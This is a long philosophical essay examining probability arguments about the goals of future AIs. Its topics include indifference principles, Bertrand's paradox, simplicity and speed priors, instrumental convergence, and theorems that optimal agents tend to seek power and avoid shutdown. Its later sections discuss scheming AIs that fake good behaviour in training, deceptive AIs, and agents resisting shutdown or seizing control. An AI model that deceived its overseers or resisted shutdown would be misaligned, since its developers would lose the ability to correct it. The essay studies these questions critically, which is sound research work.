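Proving that a kind of agent could exist doesn't establish how likely it is. If nobody knows what future AIs will want, perhaps we should treat every goal as equally likely until we learn more. Armstrong came close to this idea in his 2012 draft, in a short section on what he called the "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives.

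### Armstrong's Bayesian version

According to this version of the thesis, if people can build superintelligent AIs at all, they could build ones with more or less any goal, as far as anyone can tell before the work begins. Armstrong expected the thesis to narrow as researchers learned which methods worked, what tasks AIs would do, and whether designers could give an AI the goals they had chosen. Just before the first AIs were built, he wrote, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed". Any goal would still be possible in theory, but the likely outcome would be either the goals the designers wanted or some specific mistake.

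A commenter objected that a Bayesian should reason with probabilities, while the section discussed only what people "could" construct. The commenter added that Armstrong was clearly wrong if he meant that the goals of future AIs have a uniform distribution. Armstrong promised to restructure the section and explained that he had in mind philosophers who say that we don't know which moral theory is true, but that a rational being would certainly find out. He argued that, from our point of view, this is equivalent to saying that the AI's goals could end up anywhere, and that this type of ignorance is like any other.

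His reply works against a philosopher who finds the prospect reassuring, because someone who has no idea what the true morality demands can't be confident of liking the result. But "anywhere" is too strong, since a person can be unsure about morality and still rule out most of the goals on a long list. Suppose the philosopher thinks there is a 50% chance that morality is about happiness, a 30% chance that it is about rights and a 20% chance that it is about virtue. If every superintelligence finds the true morality and follows it, the philosopher should assign the same probabilities to its goals, and zero to making paperclips.

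Armstrong left the Bayesian section out of the paper he published in 2013. In that paper, he says that the first AIs will come from a specific team with specific methods and aims, and that the team's efforts will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. The Bayesian thesis also covered only the period before people began to build AIs, and by 2026 they had been building and studying capable ones for years.

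### Who owes an argument

Another commenter on the draft reasoned more carefully from ignorance, and thought Armstrong had taken on a burden of proof that belonged to his opponents. In the commenter's view, nobody knew anything useful about which goals go with very great intelligence, so anyone who claimed that intelligence makes good goals more likely needed to argue for it. Without such an argument, the commenter thought, learning that an agent is superintelligent shouldn't change our view of what it wants.

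Others answered, much as Goertzel did, that such an agent wouldn't be drawn at random from the possible minds. Social and economic pressures would shape its development, so its goals would probably come from its creators' goals. An AI that became intelligent by absorbing human culture might also absorb human ideas about which goals are stupid. The first commenter accepted that facts about an agent's origins could count as a specific argument. But those facts didn't support the cruder claim that a superintelligence won't cover the universe with smiley faces because that would be stupid.

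The burden-of-proof defence amounts to treating goals and intelligence as statistically independent, P(G | I) = P(G), and uncertainty can sometimes justify this. Suppose that 60% of AIs in general would care about human welfare, and that high intelligence might either raise this figure to 80% or lower it to 40%. If both effects are equally likely, the estimate for a highly intelligent AI is (80% + 40%) / 2, which is still 60%. Treating them as equally likely is also a judgement, and somebody with evidence about the effects might disagree. The same reasoning would leave a starting figure of 6% unchanged, so it gives no reason to start from 60%.

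A stronger claim can look similar. In a comment quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asks why we should expect to hit the target unless we have a specific reason to think we will be sampling from a tiny section of an enormous space. He assumes that the probability of landing in any section is roughly proportional to its size, and a sceptic can fairly ask for a reason to believe that too. People can cite the burden of proof against changing an estimate without evidence, but they can't use it to set the initial estimate.

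### The principle of indifference

People usually estimate probabilities under ignorance with the principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probability when nothing favours either. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues for it in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009). If a probability measures how much reason a person has to believe something, then someone with no reason to prefer either A or B over the other has equal reason to believe each, so the two probabilities must be equal. Huemer considers this close to true by definition, although the argument assumes that reasons come in amounts.

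To apply the principle, we have to decide what counts as a single possibility. If a stranger has a playing card in his pocket, the chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But we could also treat "three", "four" and "something else" as equally likely, which gives a four a probability of 1/3. If we then treat a four as equally likely to be a club or not, the four of clubs has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Hardly anyone would find this way of dividing the possibilities natural.

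Other cases are harder because the probability depends on which quantity we treat as equally likely to take any value in its range. Sue drove 100 miles and took between one and two hours. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and she took less than an hour and a half if it was above 66⅔. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability is 2/3.

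The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example in 1889. Draw a circle of radius r, and inside it an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. Then pick a chord at random, meaning a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to work this out:

- Choose the two ends at random. We can turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite. The answer is 1/3.
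- Choose a radius at random, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Each side of the triangle is r/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point is within r/2 of the centre. That region has an area of π(r/2)², a quarter of the circle's πr². The answer is 1/4.

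All three calculations are correct. They disagree because they spread the probability differently, and "at random" doesn't specify which spread to use. An even spread along each radius gives the inner halves of the radii half the probability, while an even spread over the area gives them only a quarter, because together they cover a quarter of the circle.

The puzzle disappears once we know how the chord is drawn. If a machine spins a fair pointer twice to choose the two ends, the answer is 1/3. Three people who each suspected a different method, without ruling out the others, would come to agree after watching the machine draw a few thousand chords. The paradox is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to get probabilities from ignorance alone, but not an objection to using probabilities in general. Philosophers still disagree about whether some version of the principle is correct. Roger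 White defended indifference principles in 2010, and *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that his defence fails.

### Dividing up goals

Goals raise the same difficulty. A future AI will either be friendly to people or not, which suggests that the probability of friendliness is 1/2. On a list of a thousand goals with only one friendly entry, the probability is 1/1,000. If that entry is replaced with 500 more specific ones, such as helping people by curing diseases or by teaching children, the list has 1,499 entries and the probability rises to about 33%, even though nothing about the AI has changed.

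A deck has 52 separate cards, so we can count the possible draws. We have no similar way to count goals, since making large paperclips and making small ones could be two goals or one. We also can't assign each goal a probability of 1/2 on the grounds that the AI will either have it or not. The probabilities of a thousand mutually exclusive goals would then add up to 500 instead of 1.

If we list every goal in full detail to avoid arbitrary groupings, the list never ends, because "make exactly n paperclips" is a different goal for every whole number n. No probability distribution can give every goal on an endless list the same probability. Since the list covers every possibility, the probabilities must add up to 1. But if each goal had the same probability p, the total would be 0 if p were zero and infinite if p were positive.

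- If p = 0, the total is 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.
- If p is greater than 0, choose a whole number n greater than 1/p. The first n goals alone have a total probability of np, which is more than 1.

Neither case gives a total of 1, so there is no such distribution.

This proof relies on the standard rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many possibilities that exclude one another. Some mathematicians and philosophers accept the rule only for finite lists. Under that narrower rule, each goal can have a probability of zero while the whole list has a probability of one. But treating the goals alike would still not settle how likely a friendly goal is. If infinitely many goals are friendly and infinitely many are not, the friendly ones could together have any probability from zero to one.

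Unequal weights avoid the problem because infinitely many of them can add up to 1, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. People who give simpler goals more weight use weights like these. We can also spread probability evenly over a continuous range, such as how strongly an agent desires some outcome, but then we have to choose a scale, as with Sue's speed and the length of her journey.

Equal weights also cause trouble on finite lists. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of 1,000 ravens, each either black or white, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every combination of colours is equally likely, the probability that the remaining 900 are all black is 1 in 2^900, a number with 271 digits. The next raven is as likely to be white as black, however many black ones we have seen.

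The same assumption would make it pointless to test an AI. Suppose that in each situation an AI either helps people or harms them, and that every pattern of helping and harming is equally likely. Even if it helps in all of its first 98 tests, there is still a 50% chance that it will do harm in the next one. Anyone who thinks that test results, good or bad, can be informative has to treat some patterns as more likely than others.

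### Huemer's restriction

Huemer proposes that we apply the principle only at the most basic level of explanation. Causes help explain their effects, earlier events help explain later ones, and parts help explain wholes. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green ones, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it is blue or green. Red has a probability of 1/2 if we divide the possibilities by the state of the lamp, but 1/3 if we divide them by colour. The marble determines the state of the lamp, so Huemer's answer is 1/3. Similarly, Sue's speed determines how long she takes to drive 100 miles, so we should spread probability evenly over speeds and answer 2/3.

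This restriction also makes it possible to learn from experience. Suppose that a process has an unknown but fixed chance c of producing outcome A each time. The chance explains the outcomes, so Huemer spreads probability evenly over the values of c between 0 and 1. The probability of getting A on each of the first i occasions is then

∫₀¹ cⁱ dc = 1/(i + 1),

and, after i such results, the probability of getting A again is

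[1/(i + 2)] / [1/(i + 1)] = (i + 1)/(i + 2).

Suppose an AI has a fixed chance of helping in each test, and all values of that chance are equally likely before testing. If the AI then helps in 98 tests in a row, the probability that it helps in the next one is 99%.

The assumption of a fixed chance is important. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, considers a rival hypothesis in which the chance stays fixed up to the latest observation and then drops to zero. This fits the record just as well, so no run of A's can count against it. If these are the only two hypotheses and they start out equally likely, the probability of getting A after 98 in a row is only 49.5%. A defender of Huemer might reply that the drop could have come at any of countless moments, so a drop at this one deserves very little probability. That reply depends on a further view about how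 to divide up hypotheses.

Smithson also doubts that the restriction settles every case. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a side is shorter than six inches is 1/2 if side lengths are evenly spread, but 1/4 if face areas are evenly spread. It isn't obvious that the length of a cube's side explains the area of its face, or the reverse. Huemer accepts that his proposal doesn't resolve every puzzle, and that people often don't know what the most basic level is. For example, chemists who spread probability evenly over arrangements of atoms would have had to start again when physicists discovered smaller particles.

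For AI, the restriction counts against an even spread over goals, because the developers' aims, the training data and the training method all help to explain which goals an AI ends up with. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* takes Huemer's view to allow an even spread over goals if goals explain an AI's behaviour, and denies that they do. But even if they do, training explains the goals, so the even spread belongs at an earlier stage. Suppose that developers might use any of three training methods, that nothing favours one over another, and that two of them produce friendly AIs. The probability of friendliness is then 2/3, however many unfriendly goals we can list. In reality, we know something about which methods developers use and why, and we should take this into account.

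### Whether friendly goals are rare on any count

Another of Huemer's examples suggests a better way to count possible AIs. Somebody creates a conscious brain and puts it into one of four million possible states, of which 100,000 are painful. The brain's physical state explains how it feels, so the probability of pain is 100,000/4,000,000, or 2.5%. Dividing the possibilities into pain, pleasure and neither would give 1/3, which seems wrong. We could similarly count the possible settings of an artificial neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs.

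A defender of counting arguments can answer Bertrand's objection with the example of an enormous network whose parameters are stored to a limited number of digits, so that the number of possible settings is finite. Some settings would presumably make the network superintelligent, and perhaps only a minute fraction of those would make it friendly. The defender can grant that there may be many ways to spread probability over possible AIs, but argue that friendly goals are rare on almost all of them unless we deliberately build in a lot of information about human values.

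Critics can reply that this counts distributions in the same suspect way. There are infinitely many distributions, so any claim about almost all of them needs a measure over distributions, and Bertrand's question comes up again about that measure. The defender can't appeal to the proportion of distributions without first explaining how to weigh them.

One version of the defender's point survives this criticism. Whatever the probability distribution, most narrow goals must be unlikely, and a blind guess at an AI's goal will almost certainly be wrong. Among a thousand mutually exclusive goals, at most nine can each have a probability above 10%, since ten such goals would total more than 100%. If we pick one of the thousand by lottery, the chance that it matches the AI's goal is at most 1/1,000.

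However, many developers are trying to build AIs that care about human welfare, and they train those AIs on human writing, which contains a great deal of information about what people value. Real training may therefore fall under the defender's exception. But an AI could learn what people value without coming to value it, and we can't work out how often that happens by counting possible goals.

Some defenders would accept this and treat the count as a starting point that later evidence can correct. Suppose that a random superintelligent network has a 1 in 10^9999 chance of being friendly, and that learning how developers trained it raises the chance to 20%. By Bayes's rule, what we learned must be about 2.5 × 10^9998 times as likely if the network is friendly as if it isn't. A ratio this large isn't absurd in itself, because evidence about training can be extremely strong. For example, hardly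 any settings of a network's parameters produce grammatical English, yet training on English text reliably finds some that do.

But nobody could estimate this ratio precisely enough. An exponent of 9997 instead of 9998 would make the final probability about 2%, and 9999 would make it about 71%. In practice, people would judge directly from what they know about training that 20% seems about right, and the count would play almost no part in the estimate.

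To take an example from biology, perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Most of the others might produce something like a lump of brain tissue. Yet intelligent animals with legs are common, because evolution didn't sample DNA sequences evenly and legs were useful. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to those of creationists, who calculate that very few possible proteins would work and conclude that evolution couldn't have found them.

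The comparison shows that a trait can be common among real organisms even if it is rare among possible ones. But it gives us no particular reason to expect friendly AIs. Legs are common because natural selection favoured them, and training might not favour friendliness. Selection can also favour traits that harm others, as it has in many parasites.

### Refusing to give a number

If ignorance doesn't justify equal probabilities, perhaps we should refuse to assign any. Economists call uncertainty without definite odds Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. One radical proposal is that complete ignorance gives every open possibility the same neutral degree of support. This support can't be a probability, because "paperclips or sand" would have no more of it than "paperclips" alone, whereas the probabilities of two goals that exclude each other add up.

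An obvious objection is that people have to act. A bookmaker might offer someone in another world, whom our fate can't affect, a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and loses one cent if it doesn't. It would be absurd to turn the bet down, and anyone who accepts seems to have a probability in mind after all.

However, accepting the bet reveals very little. Let p be the probability that humanity survives. The bet has a positive expected value if

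1,000,000,000p − 0.01(1 − p) > 0,

which is true whenever p is above about one in a hundred billion. Someone who thought only that p was between 20% and 80% would also accept. To extract an exact figure, the bookmaker would have to make this person take one side of every bet at every price. Otherwise, the person might pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if humanity survives, sell one for 80 cents or more, and decline to trade at prices in between.

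These prices never lead to a guaranteed loss, but they can lead someone to miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose one bet wins $15 if humanity survives and loses $10 if it doesn't, and another wins $15 if humanity doesn't survive and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever happens. But if p is somewhere between 20% and 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so a cautious person who considers them separately might refuse both. Someone who knows both are on offer can avoid this mistake by considering them together, so the example doesn't show that having a range is incoherent.

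The range of probabilities can also be wider for some questions than for others. We can be very unsure whether an AI will be friendly but confident that it won't spend all its time counting the grains of sand on Boracay. That goal can be no more likely than the goal of counting grains of sand somewhere, which already seems improbable given what we know about why people build AIs.

A government that must either approve or ban a new AI system can decide without an exact probability of catastrophe. Suppose approval makes sense only if the risk is below 1%, and the government estimates the risk at between 0.1% and 5%. It might reasonably ban the system because the risk could be too high. Someone who insists on an exact probability would have to choose one within that range, but the need to decide gives no reason to choose it by treating all goals as equally likely.

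## Weighting goals by simplicity

Unequal weights can cover an infinite list of goals, and the main proposal for choosing the weights is to favour goals with short descriptions. If the shortest program that specifies a goal is L bits long, the goal gets a weight of 2^−L, so every extra bit halves the weight.

The rule comes from Ray Solomonoff, who wanted a completely general theory of how to predict from past observations. He published the basic ideas in a November 1960 report, according to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the theory with a string of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then endless ones also needs a counter. Solomonoff's method adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the digits observed so far. The program that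 prints only zeros is shorter and contributes more to the total, so after ten zeros, another zero is more probable than a one.

### Why the weights add up to at most one

The weight 2^−L is the chance of producing a particular L-bit program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would add up to infinity, because the two one-bit strings have a total weight of 1, as do the four two-bit strings, and so on for every length. The theory therefore uses prefix-free programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

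A fraction 2^−L of all infinite sequences of coin tosses start with a given L-bit program. No program is the beginning of another, so no sequence can start with two different programs. The fractions therefore cover separate sets of sequences and can't add up to more than one.

This weighting can cover the infinite list of goals of the form "make exactly n paperclips". Each goal's code is n in binary, with a zero in front for every digit after the first. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so its code is 00101, which has five bits and a weight of 1/2⁵, or 1/32. The number 1 has a weight of 1/2, 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, and 4 to 7 have 1/32 each, so the total is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. In richer languages the total can be less than one, because some programs run forever without producing anything. Dividing every weight by the total then gives a probability distribution, although no computer can calculate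 Solomonoff's weights exactly.

The theory has merit as a method of prediction. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a general result for predictors that combine many others. If one of the component predictors has a weight of 2^−L, the combined predictor's total loss, in bits, exceeds that component's by at most L, however long the data. But any other positive weights give a bound of the same kind, so the result isn't specific to simplicity. It also doesn't imply that AIs get their goals in anything like this way.

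A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* makes this further assumption explicitly. The commenter imagines AIXI with a slot for its goal, filled by a random string weighted by length, and offers odds of 999,999 to 1 that the resulting agent won't want to build anime catgirls. The post's author broadly agrees, but replies that there is probably no single correct way to encode goals as strings, so the exact odds are undefined.

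### Long goals and short pointers

Suppose that two simple goals take 20 and 30 bits to describe, and that a full account of what some group of people value takes 200. Suppose also that 40 bits are enough for a pointer to the same goal, such as "whatever those people value". (All these lengths are invented.)

| Goal | Length | Weight | Compared with the 20-bit goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simple goal | 20 bits | 1 in a million | equal |
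| Second simple goal | 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 1,024 times less likely |
| Human values, in full | 200 bits | 1 in 1.6 × 10^60 | 1.5 × 10^54 times less likely |
| Human values, by pointer | 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | about a million times less likely |

The length of the full account of human values is a poor guide to how unlikely they are, because the pointer multiplies their weight by 2^160, or about 10^48. The pointer works like Christiano's envelope, which lets an agent want something without storing a description of it. People sometimes argue that human values are too complex to arise by chance, but that assumes the full account is the only way to specify them, in which case a blind draw would have no realistic hope of finding them.

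The pointer still doesn't make human values likely. The 20-bit goal is a million times as likely, and other pointers may be as short or shorter. "Whatever those people say they value" or "whatever makes those people press the button" might take 38 bits, which would make each four times as likely as the goal we wanted. The pointer is also short only if the agent or the language already has a way to pick out people and what they value. A program that had to define those ideas from scratch would be much longer.

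The philosopher Joe Carlsmith emphasises this last condition in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training. A capable AI has to understand ideas such as honesty whatever its goals, so the relevant measure is the extra information needed to turn an idea it already has into a goal. He imagines the AI's concepts in a numbered database, with pleasure at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi at position 125,355. In binary, these numbers have 4 and 17 digits, so pointing to wabi-sabi takes only 13 more bits, even though it may be a far more complicated idea than pleasure.

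Carlsmith also estimates how large such differences could be. If the database holds 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits are enough to label each one. If each bit takes up one of a neural network's parameters, pointing to an average concept uses at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network. From this he concludes that the advantage of simpler goals is probably very small. But under Solomonoff's rule, a difference of 50 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion, so the size of the advantage depends on how strongly training favours short pointers.

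Taken literally, the rule also implies that if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for an AI with a detailed picture of the world, it would be the most likely such goal even for an AI trained only to collect gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this odd prediction, and expects a link between what an AI does in training and what it ends up wanting. Weighting goals by simplicity provides no such link unless training makes some concepts easier to point to. If it does, the intended goal should also get more weight, because it comes up constantly in training.

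### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language. Solomonoff's answer was the invariance theorem. Let L_U(g) and L_V(g) be the lengths of the shortest descriptions of a goal g in two general-purpose programming languages, U and V. Then

|L_U(g) − L_V(g)| ≤ c for every goal g,

where c depends on the two languages but not on the goal. The reason is that anyone can write a translator from V into U and put it in front of any program in V. The translator has a fixed length, however long the program is, and the same is true in the other direction.

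A fixed difference of c bits can multiply a weight by up to 2^c. For example, suppose we replace the table's language with a new one in which the single digit 0 means "do whatever those people value", and the digit 1 means "run the rest as a program in the old language". The new language can express everything the old one could. The simple goals now take 21 and 31 bits, while human values take 1 bit. This change takes human values from a million times less likely than the simplest goal to a million times more likely. The theorem still holds, with c = 39. We could equally well have reserved the 0 for making paperclips.

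Sterkenburg explains that for any two fixed languages, the difference in description length per digit approaches zero as the sequences get longer. But for a single sequence, the difference can be as large as we like, depending on which languages we choose. The goal of a particular AI is more like the single sequence.

Defenders of the theory reply that people who start with different languages will agree after enough evidence. Suppose each observation of an AI is twice as likely if it cares about human values as if it has the 20-bit goal. After 30 observations, someone using the old language will have gone from odds of a million to one against human values to about a thousand to one in favour. Someone using the new language will be even more confident. Neth points out that this convergence holds for Solomonoff's exact weights, which nobody can compute, and that computable approximations don't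 always converge. Tests of an AI also wouldn't reduce the original disagreement if it would behave the same way in all of them whichever goal it had.

The theorem gives no reason to reject the new language as contrived and insist on a natural one, such as Python, though doing so seems sensible. One possible reason to prefer a language is that it gives likely things short descriptions. In the table of a hundred agents near the start, 60 wanted to help people and 5 wanted to make paperclips, so a language suited to that population could use one bit for helping people and five for making paperclips. On this approach, as *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out, simplicity is just another word for likelihood. We would have to know which goals were likely before we could say which were simple.

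### Counting and simplicity as two views of one thing

In some settings, weighting goals by simplicity gives the same result as counting possibilities. Suppose an AI's goal is stored in 50 bits of memory, and every way of filling the memory is equally likely. The AI reads as many bits as it needs to specify a goal and ignores the rest. A 20-bit goal leaves 30 spare bits, which can take any value, so 2^30 fillings produce it. Similarly, 2^20 fillings produce a 30-bit goal, and 2^10 produce the 40-bit pointer. Dividing by the 2^50 possible fillings gives probabilities of 2^−20, 2^−30 and 2^−40, which are the simplicity weights in the table.

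*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, a discussion on LessWrong, applies this to computer programs. Adding code that never runs can turn one program of 1,000 bits into nearly 2^1000 different programs of 2,000 bits that all do the same thing. Equal weights on all programs below some very large length would therefore already favour short ones. Under Solomonoff's rule, this padding gives short programs little extra weight, because each padded version has a tiny weight. If marking off the unused code takes 10 bits, all the padded versions together add only about 0.1% to the original program's weight.

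Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the equivalence to defend counting arguments in a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Counting favors goals other than helpfulness because a list of goals beginning with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list containing only "helpfulness". Simplicity favors them too, because "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness". If a program stops after "The goal is", the AI takes whatever junk comes next in its memory as its goal. If the opening words take 20 bits and the name of a goal takes another 20, all the possible endings together weigh 2^−20 and helpfulness weighs 2^−40, so some other goal is about a million times as likely as helpfulness. This assumes that nearly every piece of junk names a workable goal, and that helpfulness has no shorter name than the rest.

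A reviewer of the same post asked what counting contributes once the weights differ. Most lottery tickets lose, so any given ticket will probably lose, but that follows only because all tickets have the same chance. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible values for its chance of heads are far from 0.6, yet we can be confident the true value is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong answers hardly matters, because most of them are extremely improbable given the evidence.

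Another commenter answered that counting still works if we multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability. This is correct, and the count can decide the result. Suppose there is one friendly goal of 20 bits and there are 2^30 unfriendly goals of 40 bits. Each unfriendly goal is about a million times less likely than the friendly one, but their combined weight is 2^30 × 2^−40 = 2^−10, about a thousand times the friendly goal's weight of 2^−20. With only 2^10 unfriendly goals, the friendly one would be about a thousand times likelier than all of them combined. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that the number of goals is irrelevant, but it is right that the number establishes nothing until somebody has justified the weights.

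### Penalising slow programs

Solomonoff's weights ignore how long a program takes to run. A 20-bit program that needs a billion years to choose an action weighs as much as one that needs a second. A speed prior is a set of weights that also penalises running time. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that gives a program of L bits a weight of

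2^−L / t,

where t is the number of steps it takes to produce its output. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Schmidhuber's version is roughly 2^−2L / t, so it also penalises length twice as heavily. Unlike Solomonoff's weights, both are computable, though far too slowly for practical use.

Taking running time into account can reverse which of two agents is more likely. Suppose one agent has a 20-bit program and works out every decision from first principles, which takes 2^30 steps, while another has a 40-bit program of ready-made rules and takes 2^5 steps. By length alone, the first agent is about a million times as likely. With Filan and colleagues' weights, the agents have weights of 2^−50 and 2^−45, so the second is 32 times as likely. A speed prior therefore favours agents that rely on stored rules over agents that derive everything from a compact goal.

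It also makes pointers less likely, because working out what they refer to takes computation. If the 20-bit goal from the table takes 2^10 steps to pursue, and finding out what people value takes 2^30, the 20-bit goal's advantage over the pointer grows from a factor of 2^20 to a factor of 2^40. Even so, the full 200-bit account would be likelier than the pointer only if the pointer took more than 2^160 times as long.

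Byrnes thinks a speed prior counts against deceptive AIs, because a deceptive AI has to keep track of both the truth and the story it tells. He adds that this evidence may be extremely weak. If deception only doubles the running time, it halves the AI's weight, and a goal that is two bits shorter outweighs that penalty. If deception takes 4,096 times as many steps, the penalty is 12 bits, so an honest AI would be more likely even if its description were up to 11 bits longer.

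## What can be predicted about an agent with random goals

Suppose an AI's final goal is drawn at random from all possible goals. Bostrom argued that we could still predict some of what the AI would do without knowing its goal, because some means are useful for nearly any end. For example, a machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that makes paperclips both need to keep running, and both could use more energy and better tools.

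Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that several means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Later writers often add power, which arguably covers most of the others.

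### Useful means and what agents pursue

That thesis infers one claim from another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) calls the first Goal Realization, the claim that certain means would make many goals easier to achieve. The second is Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue those means. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) gives an example of how the first can be true without the second. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by first making itself more intelligent.

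Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right that an agent's goal determines how much a month's delay matters. But a more capable agent might need only a day to acquire the resources, and that doesn't depend on what it wants.

Thorstad adds a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: many agents would pursue these means so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their rivals, since they may care at least a little about people elsewhere. An argument that AI will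 probably cause a catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and evidence for Goal Realization is far from enough to establish it.

### Three outcomes and two options

An agent with random goals can be more likely to take one action than another. Suppose a robot can either switch itself off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then sweep the floor (B) or water the plants (C). If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, with no ties, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being the robot's favourite. The robot switches itself off only if its favourite is A, so it stays on with probability 2/3.

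The answer is the same for any distribution of desires that treats the outcomes symmetrically and rules out ties, however strong or weak the desires tend to be. More generally, if one option keeps n outcomes open and the other keeps m different ones open, the robot chooses the first with probability n/(n + m).

Now suppose we describe the sweeping in more detail and split B into two outcomes, sweeping from the door to the window and sweeping from the window to the door. There are now four outcomes, and staying on keeps three of them open, so its probability rises to 3/4. With 98 sweeping routes it would be 99%. If we instead left B whole and divided A according to whether the robot is facing the door or the window when it switches itself off, the probability of staying on would be only 1/2.

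The answers differ because each description builds in an assumption about what the robot cares about. If we count the two directions of sweeping as separate outcomes alongside A and C, we assume that the robot typically cares about the direction as much as it cares whether it sweeps or waters the plants. If it is indifferent to the direction, the probability goes back to 2/3. The principle of indifference has the same problem, because its answers depend on how we divide up the possibilities. We can't make a prediction from ignorance alone, since we need a list of outcomes that differ in ways the agent might care about.

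### Most reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves much more general results of this kind. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function R gives each state a number. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for γᵗ times as much, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward.

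There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about most of them seems to need a measure. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single measure by swapping rewards between states. For example, suppose the robot's three outcomes have rewards of 5, 2 and 1 in some order. Outcome A gets the 5 in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different numbers. All the reward functions we can produce by rearranging one set of rewards form an orbit. Roughly, a claim is true of "most" reward functions if it holds for at least half of every orbit.

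They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the total that an optimal policy would earn from s onwards, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A state has more power, in this sense, if an agent there can expect to do well at whatever it turns out to want.

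Turner and colleagues prove that if the paths from one state include a copy of those from another, perhaps with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. They also consider two actions that lead into separate regions that the agent can't reach any other way. If one region contains a relabelled copy of the other, they prove that for most reward functions, entering that region is at least as likely to be optimal as entering the other.

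One example has two rooms, each with two inner states, and a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The agent can stay indefinitely in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. According to the theorem, the agent is more likely to go right than left, and more likely to go left than to shut down.

"At least half" could mean barely half or nearly all. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli show that if the agent maximises its average reward per step, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of every orbit in this example. This is because the agent can stay forever in any of four states, only one of which is shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

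Thorstad applies the same theorem to a case in which the shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything that either room offers, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then we could make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. Or they could reply that an intelligent agent would notice how similar the dreams are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the counting of states that was supposed to show that agents avoid shutdown.

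Dreamland works like the 98 sweeping routes, except that the extra outcomes are now on the harmless side. A defender of the theorems could say that outcomes in the real world differ in more important ways than two dreams about sheep do. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what agents care about, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to hold without any such claim.

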